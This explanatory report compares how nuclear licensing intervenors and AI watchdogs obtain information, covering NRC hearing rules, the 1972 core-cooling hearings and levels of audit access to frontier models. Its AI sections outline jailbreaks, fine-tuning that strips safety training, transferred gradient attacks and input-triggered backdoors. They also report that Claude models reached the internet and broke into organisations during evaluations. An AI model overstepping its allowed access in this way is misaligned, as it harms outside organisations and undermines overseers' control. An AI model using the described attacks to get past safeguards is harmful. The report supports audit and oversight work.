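# Expertise and access barriers facing civil-society watchdogs of frontier AI developers

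## Who watches nuclear plants and AI companies from outside?

Civil-society watchdogs are private groups, usually non-profits, that scrutinise a hazardous industry without working for it or its regulator. In the United States, such groups have contested nuclear power plants for decades, often in cases before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Newer groups watch frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In both fields, the companies know far more about the product than the watchdogs do.

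A nuclear reactor stays at one site, has neighbours who would bear the worst of an accident, and cannot run without a licence, which the NRC may refuse. An AI model is a set of computer files that its developer can copy to any number of data centres, update from month to month and sell worldwide, so it has no equivalent group of neighbours. AI is easier to watch in one respect, because anyone with an account can question a released model and study its answers, whereas outsiders cannot run a reactor to see how it fails. Comparing the watchers' positions does not assume that AI models are as dangerous as reactors, or dangerous in the same way.

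### How a reactor gets its licence

A company that wants to build a power reactor can apply for a construction permit and later, once the plant is built, for an operating licence. Since 1989 it has also been able to apply for a combined licence that covers both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the early steps, which are much the same either way. The applicant submits an assessment of the plant's environmental impact and a safety analysis, which contains the design, data about the site, and an account of hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or lessen their effects. If NRC staff find that the application contains enough information to review, the agency holds a public meeting near the site and puts the application and the correspondence about it in a public database. Those papers, together with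 the regulator's questions, the answers and any later rulings, make up the docket, the official file of the case.

The staff then review the surrounding population, the geology and earthquake risk, the design, the plant's likely behaviour in an accident, its discharges, the emergency plans, and whether the applicant is technically competent to run the plant. They publish their findings in a safety evaluation report. They also write a separate environmental impact statement, and the public may comment on the draft.

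A second body of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, is independent of the staff and reports directly to the five commissioners who head the agency. It has traditionally reviewed every application as well, but a new rule will focus it on first-of-a-kind designs and other safety-significant questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), a reposted NRC release of 12 November. The change matters to outsiders because anyone may ask to speak at the committee's meetings, or send it a written comment, without first proving a legal interest in the case.

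The Atomic Energy Act also requires the NRC to hold a hearing before it issues a construction permit or a combined licence, even if nobody objects. *Just Nuclear*, a law review article by Righetti, Lewis and colleagues on how the United States sites its reactors, traces this "mandatory" hearing to 1957, when the NRC's predecessor did most of its licensing behind closed doors. The hearing is an audit of the staff's work, and citizens never had much of a role in it beyond watching and sending in written comments. In 2024 the NRC dropped the oral part and cut the usual length from about four months to eight weeks. The power reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and the Hermes 2 test reactor both went through this shorter version, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026).

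The hearing format changed again in 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule in force since 15 May, loosened the procedure. The commission's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) followed in June with a plan for informal meetings. Exchange Monitor (2026), a trade publication, reports that these meetings now take place early in the staff's review instead of after it. An early meeting may well be more useful than a late one to a citizen with a question, but it still does not make that citizen a party to the case.

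### Where an intervenor enters

Groups that want to fight an application need a different proceeding, the contested hearing, which the NRC holds only if someone requests it. The agency announces the opportunity in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Any person or group whose interests the licence may affect can then petition to become an intervenor, a party admitted to the licensing case to contest it. The petition must establish standing and raise at least one admissible contention.

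Standing is the legal interest that a person or group must show before a court or agency will hear its case. The petitioner has to identify an injury that the licence would probably cause and that a favourable ruling would probably prevent. In many reactor cases, Righetti and colleagues explain, the NRC presumes standing for people who live or have frequent contacts within about 50 miles of the plant, because a release of radioactive material could realistically harm them. An organisation can rely on a member's standing if it names the member and shows that it has their authorisation to act. A national group with an office in Washington can therefore contest a plant in Wyoming if it has a member close enough to the plant.

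A contention is a specific, supported objection to the application, so general opposition to nuclear power does not qualify. The petitioner must identify the point of law or fact in dispute, explain the basis for the objection, cite the facts or expert opinions behind it, and show that the point bears on a finding the NRC must make before granting the licence.

Righetti and colleagues recount a dispute over a nuclear waste store that shows how strictly the agency reads that last condition. Environmental groups alleged that Holtec's application contained a materially false statement about how it would contract for the waste, and they pointed to remarks in the company's newsletter that appeared to conflict with it. The NRC disagreed that the statement was false. It added that the point was immaterial in any case, because the question was whether Holtec could operate the facility safely, and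 its business intentions had no bearing on that. A federal appeals court found this reasonable in 2024.

If a petition succeeds, the case normally goes to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of one lawyer and two members with technical qualifications. The intervenor becomes a party to the case, which gives it access to documents and testimony. It may add contentions later, for example when the company amends its application, but it has to justify the late filing. The board decides the disputed points, and a party that loses before the agency can go to federal court.

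This procedure has just become faster. In March the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) proposed strict deadlines for hearings. It would keep the licensing board as the default judge, citing the board's independence and expertise, and require petitioners to supply more of their evidence in the first filing. A 2024 act of Congress prompted the proposal, as did a 2025 executive order that requires the NRC to decide on a new reactor within 18 months. The final rule, announced on 30 October, creates three tracks based on the complexity of the application and aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

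The final rule also makes hearings start earlier. They used to begin only after the staff had completed their technical review. Under the new rule they begin as soon as practicable after a contention is admitted, so an intervenor may have to argue its case before the staff's safety findings exist. The rule covers hearing opportunities that open once it takes effect, which on the NRC's timetable means early December 2026. It doesn't change the safety standards for applicants. Groups can still intervene, but they will need to have their experts ready when the hearing opportunity opens.

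### How a frontier model reaches the public

Developers train a frontier model by using computers to adjust an enormous quantity of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, modify it and inspect its inner workings. Some developers publish their weights, but the leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models private. "Training details" is a loose term for information about the training data, the amount of computing used and the methods that shaped the model's behaviour.

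The developer then runs internal evaluations, which are tests of its own model, for instance to find out whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The company need not publish the full design, the logs or the results. Its staff may also use the model inside the firm, for example to write the company's software, well before customers see it, whereas a reactor produces no power while it waits for its operating licence.

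When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card describing its tests and safeguards. Most of the large companies also have a safety framework, a set of published rules for how the company will test its models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments such policies. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, described this promise and checked whether the companies had kept it.

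The developer makes the decisions throughout this sequence. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) interviewed Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years and now argues for outside audits. Brundage said nobody forces the companies to work with independent experts: "They kind of write their own rules." Consumers, businesses and governments have to trust what the companies say about their tests.

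California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. In the European Union, a code of practice that accompanies the AI Act calls for developers of models with "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. Kahn reported in January 2026 that the United States had no federal AI regulation. President Trump had signed an executive order against states that pass their own AI rules, and his administration had not yet proposed a national standard to replace those rules.

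The Californian law and the European code both cover disclosure and testing. Neither requires a developer to win a licence at a public hearing before releasing a model, or lets a member of the public demand such a hearing. A group that thinks a system card is wrong can say so publicly, but no board has to rule on the objection and the developer does not have to answer it.

Like outsiders who watch AI companies, the NRC works mainly from what the company gives it, at least when it reviews standard reactor designs, according to its own backgrounder. But a reactor applicant must supply enough information for the agency to settle every safety question about the design, in a file that others can read, before it gets a decision. An AI developer chooses how much of its testing to describe, and usually publishes that description when it releases the product.

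### Who watches the AI developers

AI has no equivalent hearing for outsiders to join, and outside scrutiny has developed in several places at once. Some groups rate and track the companies using public evidence. The Midas Project compared what the sixteen Seoul signatories had published by February 2025 with what they had promised, and concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. SaferAI, based in France, rates how they manage risk, and the website AI Lab Watch scored them on their safety practices. "AI watchdog" here means a non-profit that publicly rates, tracks or challenges frontier developers and is not under contract to them. Much of what these groups find is a gap between what a company says and what it does, and they often have little else to go on. In the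 Holtec case, a roughly similar discrepancy did not help the environmental groups, because it did not bear on safe operation.

Other organisations test models by agreement with the developers. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how much a model can do on its own, and Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for deception and hidden aims. Both can see things that a watchdog cannot, but on terms that the developer must agree to. Their access can range from black-box access, which means only sending the model inputs and reading its outputs, to embedded evaluation, in which the evaluator's staff work inside the company almost as employees do. The paper that Brundage and more than 30 co-authors published in January 2026 grades such arrangements on four "AI Assurance Levels". Kahn reports that the external testing that companies commissioned at the time resembled Level 1, with some third-party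 tests and limited access. Level 4 would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

Other groups ask a court, an attorney general or a regulator to act against an AI developer. These groups have to start a case themselves, whereas a nuclear intervenor joins one that the applicant had to open. To start a case, a group must find a law the company may have broken and a forum that will hear the complaint.

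The categories can overlap, since a group that publishes grades may also file complaints. Brundage's institute, AVERI, fits none of them. It promotes auditing and works on auditing standards, but does not intend to carry out audits.

### Why outside watchers bear on safety

Research on "high-reliability organisations", those that run hazardous technology with very few serious failures, suggests that citizen groups can contribute to safety alongside engineers and inspectors. Roberts, who founded the field with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that it began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. La Porte, a political scientist, set out its findings in a chapter on space exploration, in a 2006 volume that NASA (2023) makes available online. He argues that careful operation is expensive and tiring, and that organisations find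 it hard to keep up without outside pressure. "Aggressive, knowledgeable" watchers, he writes, make it more likely that managers and regulators will regard spending on reliability as legitimate, that somebody will absorb the cost, and that safety rules will stand. These watchers include regulators, professional peers, former employees and "public interveners", among whom he counts citizen interest groups. He acknowledges that the research rests mainly on a few cases each of air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear plants, which are not a systematic sample. The research also does not separate the effect of citizen groups from that of regulators. La Porte is firmer that all watchers, however good their access, must have "full, credible, and current information about system performance."

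## What can a nuclear intervenor see, and whom can it question?

Most of what a citizen group knows about a reactor comes from public documents. If a licensing board admits the group as an intervenor, the company must also hand over relevant documents from its own files, and its experts must give evidence under oath. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Agency Rules of Practice and Procedure* (10 CFR Part 2, in the Code of Federal Regulations) set out these rights. Intervenors had stronger rights to question witnesses before 2004, and the NRC trimmed the rules again in a revision that took effect on 3 December 2026.

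### The public file

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) main public archive is the Agencywide Documents Access and Management System (ADAMS), a searchable online database dating from 1999. Anyone who cannot find a document there can call the reference staff of the agency's Public Document Room or visit the room by appointment on weekdays. *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, an NRC rule of October 2026, includes the usual instructions for obtaining documents.

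Section 2.390 of Part 2 makes licensing records and correspondence public by default. The NRC can withhold documents under exemptions for such things as trade secrets, security and the agency's internal deliberations. For a new reactor, a group can expect to find the application in ADAMS, as well as the staff's written questions to the company (called requests for additional information) and the company's answers. These exchanges are often the best place for an outsider to start, because they show which parts of the application the NRC's engineers found incomplete or unconvincing. A group with one part-time engineer can build on questions that a team of specialists has already asked.

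Some of the evidence never reaches ADAMS. During audits, NRC staff read calculations and other internal documents in an online reading room that the applicant controls, and the applicant keeps the documents. The staff publish a summary of the audit, and the applicant must formally submit anything the staff want to rely on. But outsiders cannot check what else was in the reading room.

The October 2026 rule may leave intervenors unable to examine more of the evidence. It lets a company applying for a commercial reactor licence draw on the Department of Energy's or the Department of War's earlier authorisation of the design as a demonstration reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects this to make its reviews more efficient. Neither department holds contested hearings like the NRC's before it authorises a reactor, so part of the safety case may rest on a review that intervenors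 had no chance to join.

The public file on an operating plant also covers what has gone wrong there. Section 50.73 of the NRC's regulations has long required operators to submit a licensee event report within 60 days of discovering certain problems, such as an unplanned reactor trip or a fault that could have disabled a safety system. The operator must describe the event, its causes, its consequences for safety, the repairs, and any similar events at the same plant. NRC inspectors, some of whom work at the site full time, also write reports and grade their findings by colour, from green for very low safety significance to red for high.

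These reports are most useful for challenging a licence renewal or a change to an existing licence. For instance, a group that doubts a company's plan for ageing pipes can look up whether pipes of that kind have already leaked. For a reactor that has not been built, such records exist only if a similar design is running elsewhere.

Each contested case also has its own docket. Section 2.303 in the eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability* requires the commission's secretary to keep the transcripts, video recordings of testimony, exhibits, correspondence and decisions. The public can read all but the protected documents online. A group that faces the same company or design in a later case can therefore read an earlier group's cross-examination or expert report.

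Finally, anyone can ask for unpublished NRC records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act covers records the agency holds, so it does not apply to papers that exist only in the company's offices. The agency may also refuse to release staff memos that record its deliberations before a decision.

### Documents from the company's files

An intervenor may want to know what the company's engineers wrote to one another, as well as what the company told the regulator. Discovery is the legal process for getting documents or testimony from an opponent. In most Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cases, it takes the form of mandatory disclosure before the hearing, under section 2.336, according to the NRC's *Amendments to Adjudicatory Process Rules and Related Requirements* (2012).

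The duty to disclose begins when the board admits the petitioner to the case. Under the rules before the latest revision, the company then had 30 days to name the experts it might call and provide the analyses behind their opinions. It also had to produce or describe every document it held relevant to an admitted contention, without waiting for a request, and update its disclosures each month. To withhold a document as privileged, it had to list the document and give enough detail for the other side to dispute the claim. The board could penalise a party that persistently failed to comply. Intervenors, including citizen groups, had the same duties.

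NRC staff separately disclose documents that include the application, correspondence with the applicant and the papers supporting the staff's review, to the extent that these are relevant to the contentions.

The admitted contention determines which documents the intervenor gets. If a board admits a contention about corrosion in buried pipes, the company must look for documents about buried pipes, and the intervenor learns nothing new about the reactor vessel. The company's own staff search for the documents and first decide which are relevant. An intervenor that suspects a gap can ask the board to order more disclosure, but it usually cannot first require an engineer to say what other documents exist. For simplified hearings, this limit appears in a section of Part 2 headed "Hearing file; prohibition on discovery".

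A group also has to write its contention before it sees any of the company's internal documents. If the only evidence of a defect is in those documents, the group may never get to see them. According to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, the NRC expects about 15 proceedings a year to draw hearing requests. It expects to grant requests in about 60 per cent of those proceedings and expects about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing.

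The new rule narrows disclosure slightly further. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed the change, it said the rule would reduce discovery burdens "for all parties". In the final version, Gayed reports, companies and other parties generally no longer have to disclose internal text and voice messages. The staff no longer have to assemble a hearing file, which collects the main papers in the case. Losing the file probably inconveniences intervenors more than it deprives them of information, since most of those papers are in ADAMS. The exclusion of messages matters more, because engineers may put doubts in a text that they would leave out of a formal memo. Although the exclusion applies to all parties, the applicant normally has far more internal messages than a citizen group does. The NRC did drop its March proposal to make petitioners supply more of their evidence in the first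 filing, before they had seen any disclosures.

### Confidential documents

Reactor companies often send the NRC two versions of a technical report, one complete and one with the proprietary details blanked out. To keep the complete version out of ADAMS, the company has to explain under section 2.390 why publication would harm it, and the NRC decides whether to accept the explanation. In November 2025 the agency removed a provision of section 2.390 on withholding confidential information. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) presents the change as part of a wider effort at regulatory reform. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) justified the deletions in that rule by saying that the provisions were inconsistent with statutes or duplicated other law.

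An intervenor can often see the complete version under a protective order, in which the board lets named people read a document if they use it only in the case and keep it confidential. Part 2's definition of the electronic docket covers such documents, giving "authorized participants" online access to files that the public cannot open. The group's expert can then rely on the hidden numbers in testimony, which the board can hear in a closed session. But the group cannot publish the numbers or discuss them with a reporter, even if it thinks they are alarming.

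A group can sometimes get access before it becomes a party. Section 2.307 allows the secretary to issue an order with procedures and deadlines for requesting sensitive material that potential intervenors may need to write an admissible contention. Under the NRC's standard orders, a group has had ten days from the hearing notice to apply, and has had to show that it is likely to have standing and that it needs the information. This partly solves the problem of needing the material before becoming a party, but only for documents the NRC already holds, and only for a group that sees the notice quickly and knows what to request.

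Readers of safeguards information, which is unclassified but describes how a plant is protected against attack, also have to pass a background check with fingerprinting. Classified material requires a security clearance. Part 2 has a separate subpart on classified material, with rules on clearances for the parties, unclassified summaries and the weight a board should give classified evidence.

### Experts under oath

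In an NRC hearing, the company's engineers, the NRC staff and the intervenor's experts normally give their main evidence in writing. They sign it under penalty of perjury, then respond to one another's evidence. Section 2.304 requires parties to file each witness's testimony as a separate document. A named engineer must therefore give reasons for claims that the company might make loosely in a brochure, and answer questions about them.

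Who may ask those questions depends on the type of hearing. In a formal hearing under Subpart G of Part 2, the parties can interview people under oath before the hearing (depositions) and send written questions that the other side must answer. They can also request subpoenas and permission to enter the site. They can cross-examine the other side's witnesses, and under section 2.703 a party can ask the board to let a technically qualified person do this instead of a lawyer.

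Most reactor cases now use the simplified procedure in Subpart L instead. The parties send proposed questions to the board, and the board decides which to put to the witnesses. A party can ask to cross-examine a witness itself under section 2.1204, but the board can allow this only if it concludes that it is necessary for an adequate record. According to Gayed, oral hearings are no longer the default under the December 2026 rule, so in some cases the whole exchange may be on paper.

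### The emergency core cooling hearings

The 1972–73 hearings on emergency core cooling show how much outsiders could learn by questioning the engineers directly. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held the hearings to settle a dispute about every large water-cooled reactor in the country. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the NRC took over its regulatory work in 1975.

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to flood the core before the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, gets too hot. Very hot cladding reacts with steam in a reaction that releases hydrogen and more heat and makes the metal brittle. If the tubes shatter, the fuel may collapse into a heap that water can no longer cool. Nobody had tested emergency cooling in a full-size reactor, so the AEC and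 the manufacturers relied on computer calculations to show that it would work.

In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho ran experiments on a small reactor mock-up, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. In several experiments, most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The AEC replied that the mock-up differed too much from a real reactor for the result to apply to one. In June 1971 it nevertheless issued interim criteria for emergency cooling, which limited the calculated temperature of the cladding to 2,300°F (1,260°C).

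The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, published a critique that summer. Citizen groups raised the issue in one licensing case after another, and the AEC moved the dispute into a single hearing on the criteria themselves. About sixty groups joined the hearing as the Consolidated National Intervenors, and the Union of Concerned Scientists provided much of their technical case. The hearing opened in Bethesda, Maryland, on 27 January 1972 and continued into 1973. It took about 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

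The groups pressed the AEC for its internal papers on emergency cooling and eventually obtained many of them, while people inside the nuclear programme leaked others. The papers showed that the AEC's specialists disagreed about the criteria. In June 1971 two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned their superiors that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to give a clear basis for licensing.

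Once the intervenors had the memos, they could question the people who wrote them. Rosen and Colmar repeated their criticisms at the hearing. Philip Rittenhouse, who studied fuel cladding at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, explained that hot fuel rods could swell and obstruct cooling water, and said that other specialists shared his doubts about the criteria. Staff of Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor that ran the Idaho experiments, acknowledged serious weaknesses in the computer programs and described the AEC's restrictions on circulating their findings. The manufacturers' witnesses maintained throughout that their calculations erred on the side of safety.

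The intervenors found a disagreement inside the nuclear programme and got the specialists to explain it in public, without a test reactor or experimental results of their own. They needed both the memos and the chance to ask follow-up questions. They would hardly have known whom to question, or about what, without the memos. If they had been unable to ask them, the AEC could have said that it had considered its staff's doubts and resolved them.

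The AEC's final rule, announced in December 1973, cut the limit on cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and added a limit on oxidation of 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point. An appendix listed cautious assumptions that companies had to build into their calculations. For example, if a pipe carrying water into a pressurised-water reactor broke, they had to treat the emergency water injected during the first phase of the accident as lost, which was close to what the engineers in Idaho had seen.

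This fell well short of what the intervenors wanted. The AEC refused their call for a halt to new licences and went on accepting calculations without a full-scale test. Later research supported the AEC more than its critics had expected. Loss-of-coolant experiments with nuclear fuel began at a small test reactor in Idaho in 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. In 1988 the NRC allowed companies to use more realistic methods, as long as they accounted for the uncertainty. The intervenors had been right that the AEC could not demonstrate its claims in 1972, but the later experiments gave little support to the fear that the cooling systems would simply fail.

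The rule also ended debate over the 2,200°F limit in individual licensing cases, because under what is now section 2.335, a party cannot challenge an NRC regulation there unless the agency grants a waiver. A group that still thinks the limit is too high has to petition for a new rule, and it has no right to cross-examine anyone while the NRC considers the petition.

### Why the NRC moved away from trials

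The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted nuclear hearings to resemble trials. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) changed the hearing rules, it recalled that the AEC in the 1950s had thought sworn testimony and cross-examination would settle complex safety questions better and make the public trust its decisions. According to a 1961 study, formal hearings also helped the AEC show that promoting the industry it regulated had not distorted its judgement on safety.

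The NRC had lost confidence in this approach by the time it wrote the 2004 rules. It wrote that, in its experience, full trial procedures were unnecessary in most cases and too often made them long and expensive. Since the 1980s it had used simpler hearings for licences to handle radioactive materials. In these, the presiding officer, who has technical training or advice, leads the fact-finding, and the parties spend less on litigation. The agency also expected many new cases about licence renewals, waste stores and new plants. It cited a 1995 advisory committee on nuclear safety at the Department of Energy to support the view that less formal proceedings could produce better decisions and more meaningful public participation.

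Section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act requires "a hearing" but does not specify what kind. For decades the AEC and then the NRC assumed that it meant a formal hearing "on the record", which under American administrative law generally resembles a trial. In 1998 the NRC's lawyers re-examined the question and concluded that Congress had left the agency free to choose the kind of hearing, except in cases about uranium enrichment plants, for which a 1990 law required a hearing on the record. They relied on Supreme Court decisions from 1972 and 1973, under which the word "hearing" alone normally does not imply a trial.

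Opponents could point to later statutes that seemed to assume the formal hearing requirements did apply. When Congress authorised three-member licensing boards in 1962, it did so "notwithstanding" certain provisions on formal hearings, a word it would hardly have needed if those provisions had never applied. The NRC answered that the drafters were only being careful. The courts had not settled the matter. A federal appeals court wrote in 1984 that there was "much to suggest" that the formal requirements applied, and in 1990 it called the question open.

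Under the 2004 rules, a reactor case goes to a simplified hearing unless it falls into one of a few categories. Section 2.310 reserves formal procedures mainly for disputes that depend on the credibility of an eyewitness to a past event, or on someone's motive or intent. A dispute between engineers about whether a cooling system will work involves neither. If the core-cooling dispute arose in a licensing case today, the intervenors would probably have to send their questions to the board.

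Public-interest groups objected that they would lose the tools they most needed. The company has the documents and employs the engineers, so a group without depositions has to take the company's word that its disclosures are complete. And a board that reads out prepared questions may miss a follow-up that someone who has spent months on the subject would ask. The Citizens Awareness Network, which had campaigned against nuclear plants in New England, and other groups challenged the rules in court. They argued that the law entitled them to a hearing on the record and that the new procedure did not qualify as one.

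A federal appeals court upheld the rules in December 2004. It found that the new procedure would meet the standard for a hearing on the record, so it did not decide whether the Atomic Energy Act requires one. The court explained that the law on formal hearings does not guarantee discovery, and guarantees cross-examination only where the parties need it for a full and true disclosure of the facts. The NRC had assured the court that its boards would allow cross-examination in those cases. The ruling helps explain how the NRC could go further this year. Gayed reports that the December 2026 rule moves uranium enrichment cases to simplified hearings too, although Congress expressly required those hearings to be on the record.

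The NRC has a fair point about technical expertise, since a licensing board's two technical members may well question a company's engineer more sharply than a lawyer would. A small group also saves money if it can avoid months of depositions. But the board sees only what the parties bring to it, and it has no particular reason to look for a dissenter whom neither the company nor the staff has called. The NRC's managers choose the staff's witnesses. Even in a formal hearing, section 2.709 allows a party to compel a particular NRC employee to testify only in exceptional circumstances, such as when that person alone knows an important fact. An internal critic can file what the NRC calls a differing professional opinion, and the agency can publish it if the author agrees. This gives intervenors a way to find today's equivalents of Rosen and Colmar, though it depends on the critic's willingness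 to come forward.

### What stays closed

Even a successful intervenor sees little of a plant's security arrangements. The NRC treats guard numbers, defensive plans and the details of security weaknesses as safeguards information or classifies them. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, wanted to contest the NRC's analysis of a terrorist attack on a spent-fuel store at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. It asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could examine the sensitive material. The NRC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011.

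The public also cannot see much of the analysis of how likely accidents are. A probabilistic risk assessment is a large computer model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to damage the core, with an estimated probability for each combination. The company usually keeps the model and submits a description. The NRC's rules for combined licences, for instance, have called for a description of the assessment and its results. The agency also runs its own models of individual plants, which it does not publish. An intervenor may therefore read that the estimated chance of core damage is very low but be unable to change an assumption and see how much the estimate changes. It may be able to obtain parts of the company's model if they are relevant to an admitted contention, usually under a protective order.

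The NRC closed off more material after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In October 2001 it took its entire website offline, then restored it piece by piece after a security review. It suspended public access to ADAMS in October 2004, when reporters found sensitive documents there, and again restored access in stages. The documents at issue included detailed plant layouts and studies of how a plant might fail. The agency later re-released many documents, some with passages blacked out. Some of the withdrawals were easy to defend, since an attacker could plausibly use a drawing that marks the vital equipment. But intervenors had used the same kinds of document to look for safety defects, and a group denied a document on security grounds can't easily judge whether those grounds are good.

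### What an intervenor can obtain today

A citizen group has a right to the following. The first two are open to anyone, and the others are open only to a group that a board has admitted to the case.

- The public file in ADAMS, with the application, the staff's questions and the answers, inspection reports and event reports (section 2.390)
- The public part of the hearing docket, with transcripts, exhibits and rulings (section 2.303)
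- The company's relevant internal documents and the names of its experts, apart from privileged papers and most text and voice messages (section 2.336)
- The other parties' sworn testimony, and the chance to answer it and to propose questions for the board to ask (section 2.1207)

For anything further it needs the permission of the board or the NRC:

- Trade secrets and other confidential documents, under a protective order (sections 2.307 and 2.390)
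- Safeguards information, after a background check, and classified material, with a clearance (section 2.307 and Subpart I)
- Cross-examination of witnesses by the group's own representative (section 2.1204)
- Depositions, subpoenas and entry to the site, in the few cases that qualify for a formal hearing (section 2.310 and Subpart G)

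## What can an AI watchdog see?

An AI watchdog can use a developer's product and read whatever the developer publishes. It normally cannot see the weights, the training process, the raw results of the developer's tests or any unreleased models. A nuclear intervenor cannot experiment on a reactor, but it has a right to relevant documents from the company's files. An AI watchdog has no comparable right unless it can bring a lawsuit that reaches discovery.

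### What is public and what is not

For a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps to itself, the public can usually see:

- the released model, which anyone with an account can question
- the system card that comes out with it
- the developer's safety framework
- risk reports, which assess the dangers of a company's models as a group and which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026)
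- occasional reports on incidents and research.

The public usually cannot see:

- the weights
- the training data and methods, beyond a general description
- the full design, logs and scores of internal evaluations
- models that the company is still testing or uses only in-house
- most records of incidents, near misses and misuse by customers.

Most of the detail is in the transcripts, the logs of what a model read, wrote and did. In July 2026 Anthropic searched the transcripts of 141,006 test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet when they should not have. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company promised to publish one of them, lightly redacted, and said it could not yet release more without exposing the organisations its models had broken into.

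System cards summarise such material, and a reader has to trust the summary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives a test's precise conditions or enough detail to judge whether its result would hold elsewhere. Readers also cannot tell whether the company softened or left out bad news. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organisations' models. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found more public information than ever about how people use AI, but not enough to tell how common harms and serious incidents are.

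A watchdog can still do useful work with published documents by noticing when one is missing. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", in which an AI system acts beyond its operator's control. In September the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could find this out without inside access, but it would have needed much more information to judge whether the models were safe.

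### Levels of access to a model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what testers can learn from different kinds of access. As far as the public knew at the time, companies gave invited outside testers little more than black-box access.

Testers with black-box access, which any customer has, can prove that a failure exists by finding one bad answer, but they can't rule out failures they haven't found, because they can't try every possible input and have to guess which ones matter. They easily miss a backdoor, for example, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They also can't tell the model's behaviour from that of the software around it. If a chatbot declines a question, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the question before the model received it.

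Developers sometimes test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not learned to refuse requests. An outsider with access to one could still only ask questions and read replies, but could find out whether the model lacks some dangerous knowledge or just declines to share it. The difference matters because users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer despite its training.

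A tester can go further by fine-tuning the model, which means training it on new examples that change its weights, and then checking whether abilities the developer had suppressed come back. They often do. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a language model's safety training. Some developers have sold fine-tuning as a service, so outsiders have had limited access of this kind to certain models.

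Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the tester can only pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. With access to the activations, the tester can train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the program does no better than chance, the internal state probably doesn't represent the user's politics, which is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of balanced answers. But the tools for reading activations are imperfect, and the program may fail only because it used the wrong part of the internal state.

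A tester who can see a model's internal workings can also calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, then use a computer to search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Outsiders have partly got around their lack of access by designing attacks on models with public weights and trying them on closed ones. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

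Someone who holds the weights can do all of this without asking permission and without the company learning which tests they ran. But Casper and colleagues point out that testers can get nearly the same results without taking the weights. The company can run the testers' own programs on the model, using its own computers, and return the results. In the paper's comparison, full access to the weights adds only the ability to copy them.

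Even with access to the weights, a tester could not learn how the company ran its own tests, or what managers did about a bad result. A tester would also need access to documents, code, training data and internal findings, which the paper calls "outside-the-box" access. Nuclear intervenors obtain mostly this kind of evidence, such as the staff memos in the 1972 cooling hearings.

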